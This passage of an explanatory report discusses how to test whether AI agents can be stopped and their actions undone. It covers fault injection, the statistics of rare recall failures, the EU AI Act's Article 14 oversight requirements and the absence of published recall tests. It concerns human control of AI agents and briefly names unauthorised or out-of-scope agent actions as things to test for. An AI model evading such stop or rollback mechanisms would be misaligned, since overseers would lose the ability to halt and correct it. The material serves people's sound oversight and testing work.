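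Tools for injecting such faults are becoming more common. *ReliabilityBench* has adjustable fault profiles that imitate failures in production. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 labelled traces of ten kinds of fault in five multi-agent systems, which staff could use to practise diagnosing faults. A company would still have to add the recall order and the measures.

A provider may treat test accounts differently from live ones, much as Railway treated API deletions differently from those in its dashboard. Once the copied system passes, the company should therefore try a few harmless recalls in the live system, such as €1 refunds to employees who have agreed to take part.

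### Why one success says little

Suppose a recall fails in 2% of cases. One test will then pass 98% of the time, so a pass is almost no evidence that the problem is absent. If p is the chance that a recall fails, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

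| Clean tests in a row | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 60 effects in the example don't count as 60 tests because they depended on the same recall order. If the program carrying out that order had crashed, most of them could have gone through together. The formula also assumes that future recalls happen under the same conditions as the tests, so 300 clean runs with a working network don't show whether recall would work during an outage.

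Fault injection makes rare conditions cheap to test, but the results then need weighting by how often each condition occurs:

overall failure rate = the sum, over all conditions, of (how often the condition occurs × the failure rate under it)

Suppose recall fails in 30% of tests where the payment company is unreachable and in 1% of the others, and the company is unreachable during 2% of real recalls. The overall failure rate for real recalls is then about 1.6% (0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1%). A tester who cut the connection in half the runs and took a plain average would report 15.5%.

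Three hundred runs of 20 minutes take 100 hours, though a company can do many in parallel with separate accounts. It could sensibly do a few hundred runs before an agent first handles payments, and a smaller set after each change to the agent's model, tools or permissions. Even the smaller set can detect a newly broken stop button, because the button would fail in nearly every run.

### What Article 14 will require

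The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

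The rule applies only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The second is AI in products, such as medical devices, that are already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The shop's refund agent probably belongs to neither group, but an agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, even with a person involved, under the Commission's draft guidelines.

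None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

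The two requirements only partly fit recall. If a recruitment agent has rejected 60 applicants by email, a recruiter can reverse the decisions, but Article 14 doesn't specify whether reversing an "output" covers its consequences, such as an applicant taking another job. The phrase "a safe state" is more useful, because stopping a task partway, as with a half-finished STRATUS undo, can leave things worse than letting it finish. But the article doesn't set a time limit for stopping or a share of effects that a company must be able to reverse, and it doesn't require a recall test.

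### Does anyone publish recall tests?

A search of research papers, official guidance and standards found no developer, auditor or standard that reports a recall test of this kind on a deployed agent. The search did not cover developers' system cards or auditors' reports, which may describe some. The closest published work, such as Khan's cancellation tests, covers only single mechanisms. Ding and colleagues point out that two common benchmarks, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one. SecondChance has since tested repair, but only in simulation.

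Official guidance is clearer about requiring recall mechanisms than about requiring proof that they work. The Australian Government's technical standard for agents requires agencies to design fail-safes such as automatic rollbacks and set minimum requirements for kill switches. Its evaluation criteria cover task success, tool choice and how well tools recover from faults, but include no test of stopping an agent or undoing its effects. The Australian Signals Directorate separately recommends live interruption, reversibility, chaos testing and regular tests of incident response. An organisation that followed all four would have most of what a recall test needs.

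Standards and audits also come close to covering recall. The summary of ISO's TS 8200 (2024), a specification on the controllability of AI systems, covers handing over control and ways to verify it, but doesn't mention undoing effects. AIUC-1, a standard for auditing AI agents, requires outside experts to test an agent's tool calls at least every three months. The description in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* lists unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's scope, but not recall. The audits also cover plans for AI failures, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

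Those quarterly tests would be the easiest place to start. The assessors already make agents act in ways they shouldn't, so they could order a recall partway through and count the actions that remain. Until someone publishes such results, a company buying an agent will have to ask the supplier for counts by type of action, with unknown outcomes listed separately.
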